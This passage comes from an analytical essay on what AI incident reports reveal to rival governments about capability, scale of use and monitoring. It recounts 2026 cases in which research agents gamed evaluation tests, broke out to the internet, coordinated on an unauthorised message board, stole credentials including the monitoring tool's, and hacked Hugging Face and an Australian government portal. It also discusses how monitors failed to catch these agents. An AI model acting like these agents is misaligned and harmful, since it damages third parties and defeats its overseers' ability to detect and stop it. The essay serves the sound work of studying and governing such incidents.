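| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The choice of scoring rule therefore decides whether OpenAI appears to be behind Anthropic or far ahead of it.

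It isn't obvious whether a foreign government should count a model's cheating as failure. It should if it wants to know what the model can do within the rules. If it is worried about an agent that ignores the rules, some of the cheating is the ability it cares about, although a trick that works on METR's test files may be useless against a bank.

METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A rival reading an incident report would have neither the private scores nor the model's raw reasoning, so its estimate would probably be less accurate than METR's.

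A model's skill at hacking is also a poor guide to its other skills. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the agents its researchers use every day succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Hacking is closer to the work models do best, because an agent can immediately check whether it has got in.

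The technology commentator Ramez Naam goes further, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research task that agents can complete inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than a test. An intrusion into a working company is a messy, real task, so it avoids this weakness of benchmarks. But it is only one event, which the report's sender did not plan and nobody scored.

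### Released and unreleased models

A government can find out what GPT-5.6 Sol can do by opening an account, under another name if necessary, and testing the model. A report about a released model adds only what a customer cannot see, such as its behaviour without filters or with a larger computing budget. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 agents had taken part in the attack without their usual filters. This has some value to a rival, which can test the filtered version and estimate how much the filters reduce the model's capabilities.

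Anthropic's espionage report probably revealed even less about model capability to Beijing. If Anthropic attributed the campaign correctly, people working for the Chinese state had already watched Claude carry it out and had better records of its successes and failures than the report contained. A third government that had not tried anything similar would have learned much more.

Outsiders can't test an unreleased model by opening an account, as they can with a released one. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, so its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. OpenAI's disclosure of the research model revealed a system that no public measurement covered.

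A METR study of Anthropic gives an idea of what unreleased models add to an estimate. It measured how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 than before. The published figure, in the documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9 times, and METR attributed the difference to including new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Both figures also come from tests that are easy to score, which may exaggerate the improvement.

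Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of those developers are in China. But one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts. A government that cut the same kind of evidence from a notification could expect the same reaction from the rival it was trying to warn.

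Readers can still guess which models a report covers when it withholds their names. METR's chart in that study labelled some unreleased models only by number. Within days, dprkay (2026), writing pseudonymously on the forum LessWrong in *dprkay's Shortform*, matched two of them to public models with the same dates and concluded that each pair were different versions of the same system. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay estimated was about three weeks of progress at the chart's rate of 29 points a year. dprkay also guessed that another numbered model belonged to Anthropic's Mythos line, mainly because of its timing and high score. These are one outsider's guesses, but an intelligence service could make them just as easily and might have other sources to check them against.

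### Leads and lags between states

A rival can use a time horizon to estimate how many months separate its own models from the sender's. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival's best model has a horizon of 3 hours and an incident suggests 12 hours for the sender's. The gap is two doublings. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which makes the lead about 262 days, or nearly nine months. With the 165-day doubling time from METR's earlier set of tasks, the lead would be about eleven months.

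Small changes in measurement can greatly change the apparent lead. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% when METR moved to its newer tasks, although the model was the same. At one doubling every 131 days, that equals almost three months of progress. The gap between the lowest and highest of METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol equals about 20 months. An analyst who read only one of those values could place the United States nearly two years too far ahead or behind.

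Equal multiples in time horizon may not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model's time horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises more steadily, and the method is more reliable for comparing two advanced models than for comparing an advanced model with a weak one.

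Dates are often better evidence of a lead than estimated horizons. According to OpenAI's August report, the internal model that attacked the company's systems on 19 July came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, so it had a model of that family running at least six weeks before customers could use one. A rival that compared only release dates would have underestimated the American lead by at least that much, unless its own companies were holding models back for just as long.

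Chinese AI companies may well have internal models more powerful than their public ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a passage that thezvi quotes, says AI companies do, and he draws no distinction between countries. American analysts can't easily check, because they have so few Chinese incident reports to read. If Washington sends many notifications and Beijing sends few, China will get a better estimate of the gap between the two countries' models than the United States will.

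Reports also offer weak evidence of which models a rival's own people prefer. If a Chinese state group chose Claude for espionage in 2025, it may have thought Claude was better than the available Chinese models, but it may also have wanted to hide among ordinary American traffic. Tencent's evaluations of other developers' models are even weaker evidence, because companies everywhere test their competitors' products.

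A rival can avoid much of this guesswork if a report names a test that the rival can obtain. OpenAI's figures imply that its models together solved 700 of the 898 cybersecurity tasks. A Chinese laboratory with the same test could run its own models without filters, give them large budgets and count how many of the 700 they solve. OpenAI's figure pools many attempts by different models, so a lower Chinese score might only mean fewer attempts. But the laboratory could still compare models on the same tasks, without estimating how long a human would need to break into Hugging Face.

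## What a report reveals about the scale of use

A rival wants to know how much the sender runs its models because that largely determines how much work the sender gets out of them. A thousand copies of a good model can check more code, or attack more networks, than ten copies of a slightly better one. A report discloses scale directly if it gives the number of agents, sessions or users. Otherwise, the rival can try to infer scale from how often incidents happen. A reported number is far more reliable, but it covers only what the sender chose to count.

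### Counts in the text

The fullest counts so far come from the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved 1,200 communicating agents and 700 attackers. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, or nearly 60 each. These counts are probably close to complete, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

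The same report says that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents on the hacking test. This figure is less precise than the 1,200 agents on the message board, but it is a better guide to scale. Even if the total was only 10,000, a reader who took 1,200 for the size of the test would underestimate it by a factor of more than eight. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the test's 898 tasks, it ran each task at least 11 times.

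The agents on the board were also unusual in that most had tasks that were impossible or nearly so. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the hardest 22% of the test. With fewer broken tasks, OpenAI could have run just as many agents and had far fewer on the board.

These figures describe one test in one week. They leave out the agents that served customers, wrote code for OpenAI's staff or took part in training, so they give only a minimum for the company's total capacity. They also don't show how many agents ran at once. OpenAI started them in batches, with more on 10 and 11 July, and many stopped together early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. An analyst can't conclude from this that OpenAI had run short of computing power, because a scheduled end or a crash would look the same.

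A count of agents also does not convert easily into computing power, because the agents' token allowances varied widely. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI removed some quantities from their description of the transcripts to protect its intellectual property. The company evidently considered the amount of work per agent more sensitive than the number of agents.

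A hurried analyst could also mistake fragments for whole messages. The storage area that the agents used as a message board held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of those were messages and files that agents had left for one another, mostly in fragments. The investigators reassembled them into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items they could not classify. Counting all 1.2 million separately would overstate the total by a factor of about 17.

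Some disclosures of scale have nothing to do with the incident. OpenAI let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to eventually 400 million. They may have used much less, but a rival still learns that in mid-August OpenAI was willing to let a team of three outsiders use that much capacity.

Incident reports also disclose the scale of governments' own AI use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in July, while the institute was testing their hacking skills. The institute ran the test 122 times across seven models. OpenAI's test was at least 80 times larger, but a rival shouldn't conclude that Britain does little testing, because AISI was comparing a new practice network with an old one, which doesn't take thousands of runs.

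### Working back from the number of incidents

If a report contains no count, the rival can start from how many reports it has received:

reports = use × incident rate × share detected × share reported

Use is the amount the sender runs its agents, in agent-hours (one agent running for one hour). The incident rate is the number of incidents per agent-hour. The last two terms are there because the sender doesn't notice every incident and doesn't report every one it notices. Rearranged, the formula gives the quantity the rival wants:

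use = reports ÷ (incident rate × share detected × share reported)

In a hypothetical example, a state sends a rival 6 incident reports in a year. The rival believes that the state's agents cause one incident per 10 million agent-hours, and that the state detects all its incidents and reports half. The rival would therefore estimate 20 million agent-hours per report and 120 million in total, equivalent to about 13,700 agents running continuously all year.

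Incidents depend partly on luck, so the same amount of use could easily have produced 4 reports or 9. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, gives the chance of each count for a given average. An average of 2.2 reports a year gives a 2.5% chance of 6 or more, and an average of 13.1 gives a 2.5% chance of 6 or fewer. Those averages are the ends of a 95% range, and multiplying them by 20 million agent-hours per report gives about 44 million to 261 million agent-hours.

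The range narrows as reports accumulate (the figures are invented, and each report again stands for 20 million agent-hours):

| Reports in a year | Best estimate, million agent-hours | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |
| 6 | 120 | 44 to 261 |
| 20 | 400 | 244 to 618 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 916 to 1,545 |

If a notification channel carries only disasters, as Chan expects, the rival would stay near the top of this table, but Triolo's lower threshold for notification would move the rival towards the bottom.

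More reports do not correct a wrong assumption about the incident rate or the share of incidents reported. Suppose the rival thinks the rate could be anywhere from one incident per 5 million agent-hours to one per 20 million, and that the sender might report anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the incidents it detects. The best estimate from 6 reports would then be between 40 million and 480 million agent-hours, before allowing for chance variation in the number of incidents. The share of incidents detected, which depends on the sender's monitoring, adds further uncertainty.

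A rise from 6 reports one year to 12 the next is weak evidence that use has doubled. A rival could estimate the change in use without knowing the rate or either share if all three stayed the same, because they would cancel out. But even if use hadn't changed, 18 reports would split between two years at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. The rate and the shares are also unlikely to stay the same, because a developer usually improves its monitoring after an embarrassing incident and then finds more incidents.

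### Where the incident rate comes from

A rival can most naturally estimate the incident rate from its own agents. If it runs similar models, it can divide the incidents in its records by the hours its agents worked. It will miss some incidents, so its measured rate will be too low. But the sender also misses some, and if the two governments' companies detect about the same share, the errors cancel, so the rival can use its measured rate and leave the share detected out of the formula. This works only to the extent that the two countries' models, safeguards and tasks are alike. A Chinese analyst who applied the incident rate of cautious customer-service agents to American agents that write and run code all day would greatly overestimate American use.

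In published tests, AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, sampling error would give a range of about 4% to 15% for the true rate. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and other material it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and the real uncertainty is wider.

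The rate also varied widely between models. Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, a rate of 21%. The other used GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times, a rate of 3%. None came from the 44 runs with the five other models. A rival that doesn't know which model the sender mostly uses can hardly know which rate to apply.

The rival would also have to decide what to count. AISI listed 19 unauthorised actions in those 10 runs, most of them from one agent's sustained effort, but treated them all as one incident. Counting actions instead of incidents would make the rate 19 times higher. The Hugging Face incident poses the same problem, since 700 agents produced what any government would report as one event.

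Applying a test rate to ordinary use gives absurdly low estimates. If each of the 122 runs lasted a day (an invented figure), a run with unauthorised action occurred about once per 290 agent-hours. In the earlier example, with 6 reports and half of incidents reported, that rate implies the sender's total use for the year was about 3,500 agent-hours, or one agent running continuously for less than five months.

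The test rate was so high largely because of how AISI ran the test. It gave the agents a hacking problem and open internet access, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI then searched every run for misconduct, which no company does for all its customers. AISI warns in its report that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

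Test conditions alone can change the measured rate of misbehavior more than a hundredfold, as OpenAI found when it tested a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A rate a hundred times lower makes the inferred scale of use a hundred times larger. Test rates can also be too low for some purposes, because they leave out people who deliberately misuse a model. If a sender's reports cover criminals and spies as well as misbehaving agents, the rival needs rates for both deliberate misuse and agent misbehavior.

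### Serial numbers

The Allies had a similar problem in the Second World War, when they wanted to know how many weapons Germany was making. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment in early 1943. German factories numbered tyres, gearboxes and tanks to trace faults and supply the right spare parts. From these numbers, the Allies could also work out how many the factories had made.

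Where numbers run upwards from 1 without gaps, a few of them are enough for an estimate. If the highest number seen is m and the sample contains k items, the average gap between the numbers is about m ÷ k, and the true total probably lies about one gap above the highest:

total ≈ m + m ÷ k − 1

The embassy's analysts usually had to do more than this, because German tank numbers had gaps. Each new model began at a fresh block of 100. The analysts noticed that low numbers within the blocks turned up more often than high ones, and worked out from this how much of each block the factories had used. They had only two Panther tanks to study, so they turned to the rubber tyres on the wheels, which carried numbers identifying the moulds that had made them. From these the analysts estimated how many moulds existed, and British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce.

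German records captured after the war allowed a check:

| Output | Estimate from markings | Other Allied estimates | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| Tanks, August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |
| Panther tanks, February 1944 | 270 | Rumours of large numbers | 276 |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 900,000 to 1,200,000 | 186,100 (average for 1943) |

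The June 1940 estimate was 39% too high, a large error compared with the others but far smaller than the conventional estimate's. Ruggles and Brodie say that more than 90% of the estimates they checked had errors too small to matter, and that all the large errors were underestimates. They blame the conventional estimates partly on a "myth of German invincibility". Analysts had so many contradictory reports that they fell back on whatever seemed reasonable to them. A rival that already believes the sender is far ahead could likewise interpret incident reports to fit that belief.

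Sequence numbers in incident reports could reveal how many cases a state has logged, much as gearbox serial numbers revealed tank production. In an invented example, a sender copies its internal case numbers into four notifications to a rival: 112, 245, 310 and 380. The formula used for tanks gives an estimated total of 474 cases, and the rival can be 95% confident that there were no more than about 800. By that estimate, it has seen fewer than 1% of the cases the sender logged. If the rival had instead assumed that the sender reported half its incidents, and used the earlier rate of one per 10 million agent-hours, it would have put the sender's use at 80 million agent-hours. With the case numbers, the estimate is 4.7 billion. That is too high if the log includes false alarms and minor faults that the rate doesn't cover, as most such logs do, but the rival has still learned a good deal that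 the sender never meant to disclose.

A sender can prevent this by giving each notification a random identifier. Replacing one label while leaving the others alone may not be enough. After 1940 German tank factories had to replace their names with three-letter codes, and Krupp's Magdeburg plant filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them. Other factories changed their plates but kept their old blocks of serial numbers, or their army inspectors kept using the same numbered stamps, and the analysts used these to identify the factories. A government makes the same mistake if it gives a model a code name but leaves its true release date in the report.

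OpenAI seems to have been alert to this. Agents on the message board chose their own names, and one called itself PHASEONE plus a second part that Wijk and colleagues had to replace with "[big]" because OpenAI considered it intellectual property. The substitute suggests a large number, though an outsider can't tell what it measured. The agent that started the board named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. An analyst might mistake it for the 10,841st agent, since that would fit the "tens of thousands".

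Numbers issued in sequence may still count the wrong thing. When Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London, the numbers on their components showed output rising sharply, but the rate of launches did not match. Allied analysts learned only later that a shortage of sheet metal was holding up final assembly. Account or session numbers in an AI report could mislead in the same way, since a developer may create many sessions that do little or no work.

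The wartime sample was also biased, as incident reports are. Almost 60% of the first tyres were from aircraft, though aircraft tyres were only about 15% of production, because so many came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts corrected for this by estimating aircraft and truck tyres separately. Recent AI incident reports come disproportionately from tests of hacking skill. A rival would do better to estimate that kind of use separately than to treat the reports as a sample of everything the sender runs.

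### Estimates from chips and company statements

A rival already has some public evidence of the scale of use. Companies publish figures for users and revenue, chipmakers report their sales, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes estimates of chip sales and data-centre capacity from evidence such as company accounts, building permits and satellite images.

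An analyst can estimate agent-hours by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run, the share of that time spent running agents, and the number of agents each chip can support. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 chips that run all year, spend 20% of their time on agents and support one agent each would provide about 175 million agent-hours. The number of chips is usually the most certain of these inputs. Outsiders have much less evidence about how a company divides its chips between training and use, and the number of agents per chip changes with every new model.

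An analyst can partly check an estimate of use by dividing revenue by the price of a token. This method misses internal use, which brings in no money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so an estimate based on chips would include them but one based on sales would not.

Six incident reports improve a chip-based estimate more when that estimate is less precise. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival trusts its chip-based estimate to within a factor of 3 either way, and its combined figure for the incident rate and the two shares to within a factor of 5. Chance variation in such a small count adds more error, so the incident-based estimate is good to within a factor of about 6. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined estimate good to within a factor of about 2.6, a small improvement on 3. If the chip-based estimate had been good only to within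 a factor of 10, the same six reports would have improved it to about 4. American analysts may be closer to the second case when they study China, where smuggled chips and computing rented abroad make the total harder to count.

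## What a report reveals about monitoring and speed of response

To estimate how much a sender runs its models, a rival has to guess what share of incidents the sender detects. Incident reports often contain evidence on this because they usually include how the incident was discovered, such as whether an alarm went off, a staff member noticed something odd, someone came across it in old records months later, or the victim found it first. The dates in the report show how quickly the sender understood what was happening and acted.

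### Who noticed

An incident detected by an automatic alarm reflects best on the sender of the report, because it shows that the sender watches for that kind of activity at all hours, though not that anyone acts on the warning. What set off the alarm also matters. OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The alarm of 19 July started the company's response, but OpenAI says it concerned activity against its own systems that had no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an alarm went off because its agents were inside another company's systems. A rival would conclude that in July OpenAI could see some of what happened on its own network and very little of what its agents did beyond it.

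Staff are a less consistent safeguard because they see only what they happen to look at. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. A rival would learn more from this about how poorly OpenAI's teams shared information than about its monitoring tools.

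A sender that finds an incident by searching old records has weak live monitoring but good storage. OpenAI reviewed what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. A rival can infer that OpenAI still had usable records of June's runs in August and could search them on that scale.

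Monitoring looks weakest when someone else finds the incident, as Hugging Face did in July. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI has acknowledged other incidents only after third parties reported them publicly, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software packages.

Public cases make monitoring look worse than it is. Suppose a company's monitors catch 18 of 20 incidents early, and victims discover the other two. If only those two reach the news, a foreign analyst sees two incidents that the company missed and may conclude that its monitors catch almost nothing, when they catch 90%.

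### The Hugging Face chronology

OpenAI's technical report contains a long table of events, many timed to the minute in UTC. With the surrounding text, it gives this sequence for 2026:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to an internal OpenAI server | Nobody |
| 12 May | Agents begin leaving messages for one another there | Nobody |
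| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, at around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server | Nobody |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace unusual network activity to a hacking test and let the test continue | Automatic alarm |
| 4–5 July | The server fails; staff find the break-in and take the server offline | Automatic alarm, after the failure |
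| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | Alarm at 12:03 UTC; staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | Automatic alarm |
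| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement | |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining copies of the research model | |

Willison dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July rather than 17 July, so even a well-documented timeline may be off by a day.

OpenAI had three chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face: the team's observation in May and the alarms of 27 June and 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents this as the main news in the report, and OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June decision is the most interesting to a rival. The alarm worked, and the on-call staff correctly traced the activity to a test and to the message board. But a company that pays for the computing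 its agents use to practise hacking must expect alarms about activity that looks like hacking, and the staff judged that they didn't need to stop the run.

### Four intervals

An analyst can divide any such timeline into four parts:

- start to detection, which is the detection lag;
- detection to understanding, the time the sender needs to work out what happened and who or what did it;
- understanding to containment, the time it then takes to stop the activity;
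- containment to notice, the time before it tells the victim, a regulator or another government.

The Hugging Face record is detailed enough to calculate all four, but each depends on which dates the analyst picks. The detection lag to the alarm of 19 July is 90 days counted from the stray file in April, 54 days from when agents first reached the internet in May, 11.5 days from their return to the internet on 8 July, and about eight days from their entry into Hugging Face's production systems.

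The end of the interval is just as uncertain, because it depends on what counts as detection. Somebody at OpenAI saw something wrong in May, almost as it happened, but it took until 19 July for people with the power to stop the agents to know roughly what they were dealing with. Writers who give a detection date without defining detection have chosen between these meanings, usually in their own favour.

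OpenAI understood that its agents were behind the intrusion about a day after the alarm of 19 July, but 23 days after the alarm of 27 June. It made the connection only when it compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face, so its own monitoring doesn't explain the quick result in July. If the victim had not investigated thoroughly and gone public, the 23 days could have been far longer.

Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm and before they understood the incident. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had control of one of the machines that ran their test environment, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that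 they had used for messages. The number of accounts suggests that many had existed for some time without anyone objecting.

Full containment took much longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it then found one more little-used copy and shut it down on 29 July. An analyst could fairly put OpenAI's containment time at under six hours or, counting the last copy, at ten days. The late discovery indicates that the company did not have a complete list of where its most dangerous model was running.

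Notice was the fastest part. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later.

The dates of the alarms are weak evidence about staffing. All three alarms went off on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). At 12:03 UTC on 19 July it was five in the morning in California, so part of the delay before anyone stopped the tests may be because staff were asleep. But three alarms would all fall on weekends by chance about 2% of the time, and an analyst who looks for enough patterns in a timeline will find some that are coincidences.

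### Research and products

OpenAI says it missed so much mainly because it watched its research less closely than its products. According to OpenAI, a second model can review risky actions in its coding product before they go ahead. Research runs often lacked this check, as well as the usual filters and instructions. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but mostly where its own staff were using coding agents. When it later tested the reviewing model on some of the July runs, it found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

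A rival can't judge how well a company monitors its own tests from how well it monitors its customers, or the reverse. When Anthropic caught a group of spies using Claude in 2025, it showed that it could monitor its customers to some extent, but gave no evidence of how well it monitored its own tests. This matters because companies run their strongest models in research first, and may never sell some of them.

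OpenAI says it has since extended the reasoning monitor to training and testing, and wants it to cover every run in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something. OpenAI expects staff paged for a severe alert to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. A rival can now see how quickly OpenAI aims to respond to an alert. The detection lag is still unknown, because the notification target covers only the time after the monitor flags something.

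### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows much longer intervals. On 18 June (UTC), OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September.

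Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's notification email, but it uses the UTC date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. In Canberra time, the agent got in early on 19 June and the email arrived early on 10 September, 83 days later.

| Interval | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start to detection | About 8 days from entry to the alarm of 19 July | Up to 55 days |
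| Detection to understanding | About 1 day | Little, since the review of old runs identified the model at once |
| Understanding to containment | Containment began first | 34 days until Services Australia took the portal offline |
| Containment to notice | 1 day to the victim, 2 to the public | Notice came 5 days before containment |

OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for about four weeks when it emailed the Australian authorities in September. It waited because it wanted to finish investigating first, according to Diário de Notícias' *OpenAI admite falha após IA aceder a plataformas do Governo australiano*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. In the same statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, OpenAI also listed activity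 on the websites of three other Australian public bodies and claimed that its current monitoring would have detected the breach and paged staff.

That claim reassures Australians, but a rival can infer from it that in June no monitor was tracking this kind of run closely enough to page anyone, and that the improvement came between June and late September.

The Australian government also had delays. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. The cybersecurity team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and did not begin to validate it until after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, marked the incident as low impact and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The AI Safety Institute, the government's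 specialist body, learned of it the same day, after a ministerial adviser had asked whether anyone had told the institute.

Information Age based its account on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. A foreign intelligence service reading them would learn more about how the Australian government handles a warning than about OpenAI's process for sending one. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, which confirmed that the systems had missed it.

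Notifications therefore reveal something about both the sender and the recipient. If Washington used the planned channel to warn Beijing of an intrusion, American officials could see how long Beijing took to reply, ask a competent question and fix the vulnerability.

### Other late discoveries

Anthropic published its own disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests going back to April. Depending on the day in April, the time from the earliest event to public notice was between 91 and 120 days. That period includes the time Anthropic took to detect the breaches, investigate them and decide to publish, and detection can be separated from the rest only with a date of discovery.

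Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Moonshot's case gives American analysts a rare Chinese example, and it is some evidence that slow discovery is not just an American failing. Four companies in two countries all took months, probably because hardly anyone was closely watching agents in research at the time.

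The timing of these disclosures may exaggerate the lags. OpenAI searched its old records because of the Hugging Face intrusion. If other companies did the same, the delays in their reports reflect how long it took before someone had a reason to look. A company that never searched its old records would have no such delays to report.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six accounts of misbehaving models alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The accounts included dates of discovery, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists 25 May, 9 July and 9 August among them. The gaps between discovery and publication were 114, 69 and 38 days. The later discoveries have shorter gaps because all six accounts came out on the same day.

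### Estimating coverage from two lists

A rival with a long enough list of incidents can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many the sender is missing, even though neither side's list is complete. Ecologists use the method to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

In an invented example, the sender has reported 30 incidents. The rival has its own list of 20 from victims, public sources and espionage, and 8 of those also appear among the 30. The sender therefore reported 8 of the 20 incidents that the rival could check, or 40%. If that share holds for all incidents, then 30 is 40% of the total:

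total ≈ 30 × 20 ÷ 8 = 75

Between them the two sides know of 42 incidents (30 + 20 − 8), so about 33 have escaped both lists.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 checks. With 8 successes in 20, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which puts the total between about 47 and 157 incidents. The two sides may also describe the same event so differently that the rival doesn't recognise the match. If it had missed two of the 8 matches, it would have estimated 100 incidents and 30% coverage.

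The more serious problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on the rival's list is no more and no less likely than any other to be on the sender's. A large, destructive incident tends to get onto both. Suppose that the true total is 150, with 50 conspicuous incidents and 100 quiet ones (all figures invented):

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
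| True number | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Sender reports | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Rival knows independently | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Expected in both lists | 8 | 0.2 | About 8 |

The rival would have the same data as before, 30, 20 and 8, and would again estimate 75 incidents and 40% coverage, when the true figures are 150 and 20%. Sorting incidents by size and estimating each group separately would help, but here it would leave the rival with only a few quiet incidents and probably no matches among them.

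Notification between governments would make this bias worse, because a sender has the most reason to report incidents that hurt the rival's own companies, which the rival is also most likely to know about. Reports that follow press coverage create the same problem. If OpenAI acknowledges an incident after a third party has published it, its acknowledgment is not evidence that its monitoring would have found the incident. A careful analyst would count only incidents that the sender reported before anyone else.

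The sender's and the rival's lists of incidents can also overlap too little, which leads the rival to underestimate the sender's monitoring. This can happen when the sender reports mainly what its own alarms catch, while the rival hears mainly from victims whose attackers set off no alarm.

### Undetected or withheld

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would be the share of incidents that the sender detects multiplied by the share of those that it reports. A result of 40% could come from a sender that detects 40% of incidents and reports them all, one that detects 80% and reports half of those, or one that detects every incident and reports 40%. A rival planning an operation against the sender would draw different conclusions from each case.

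An incident can go unreported because the developer does not know about it or because it decides not to disclose it, and both happened in 2026. Agents from OpenAI took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and OpenAI officials knew but decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited by The Business Times. OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Until Reuters published, an outsider could not have distinguished this case from the Medicare breach in July, which OpenAI did not yet know about.

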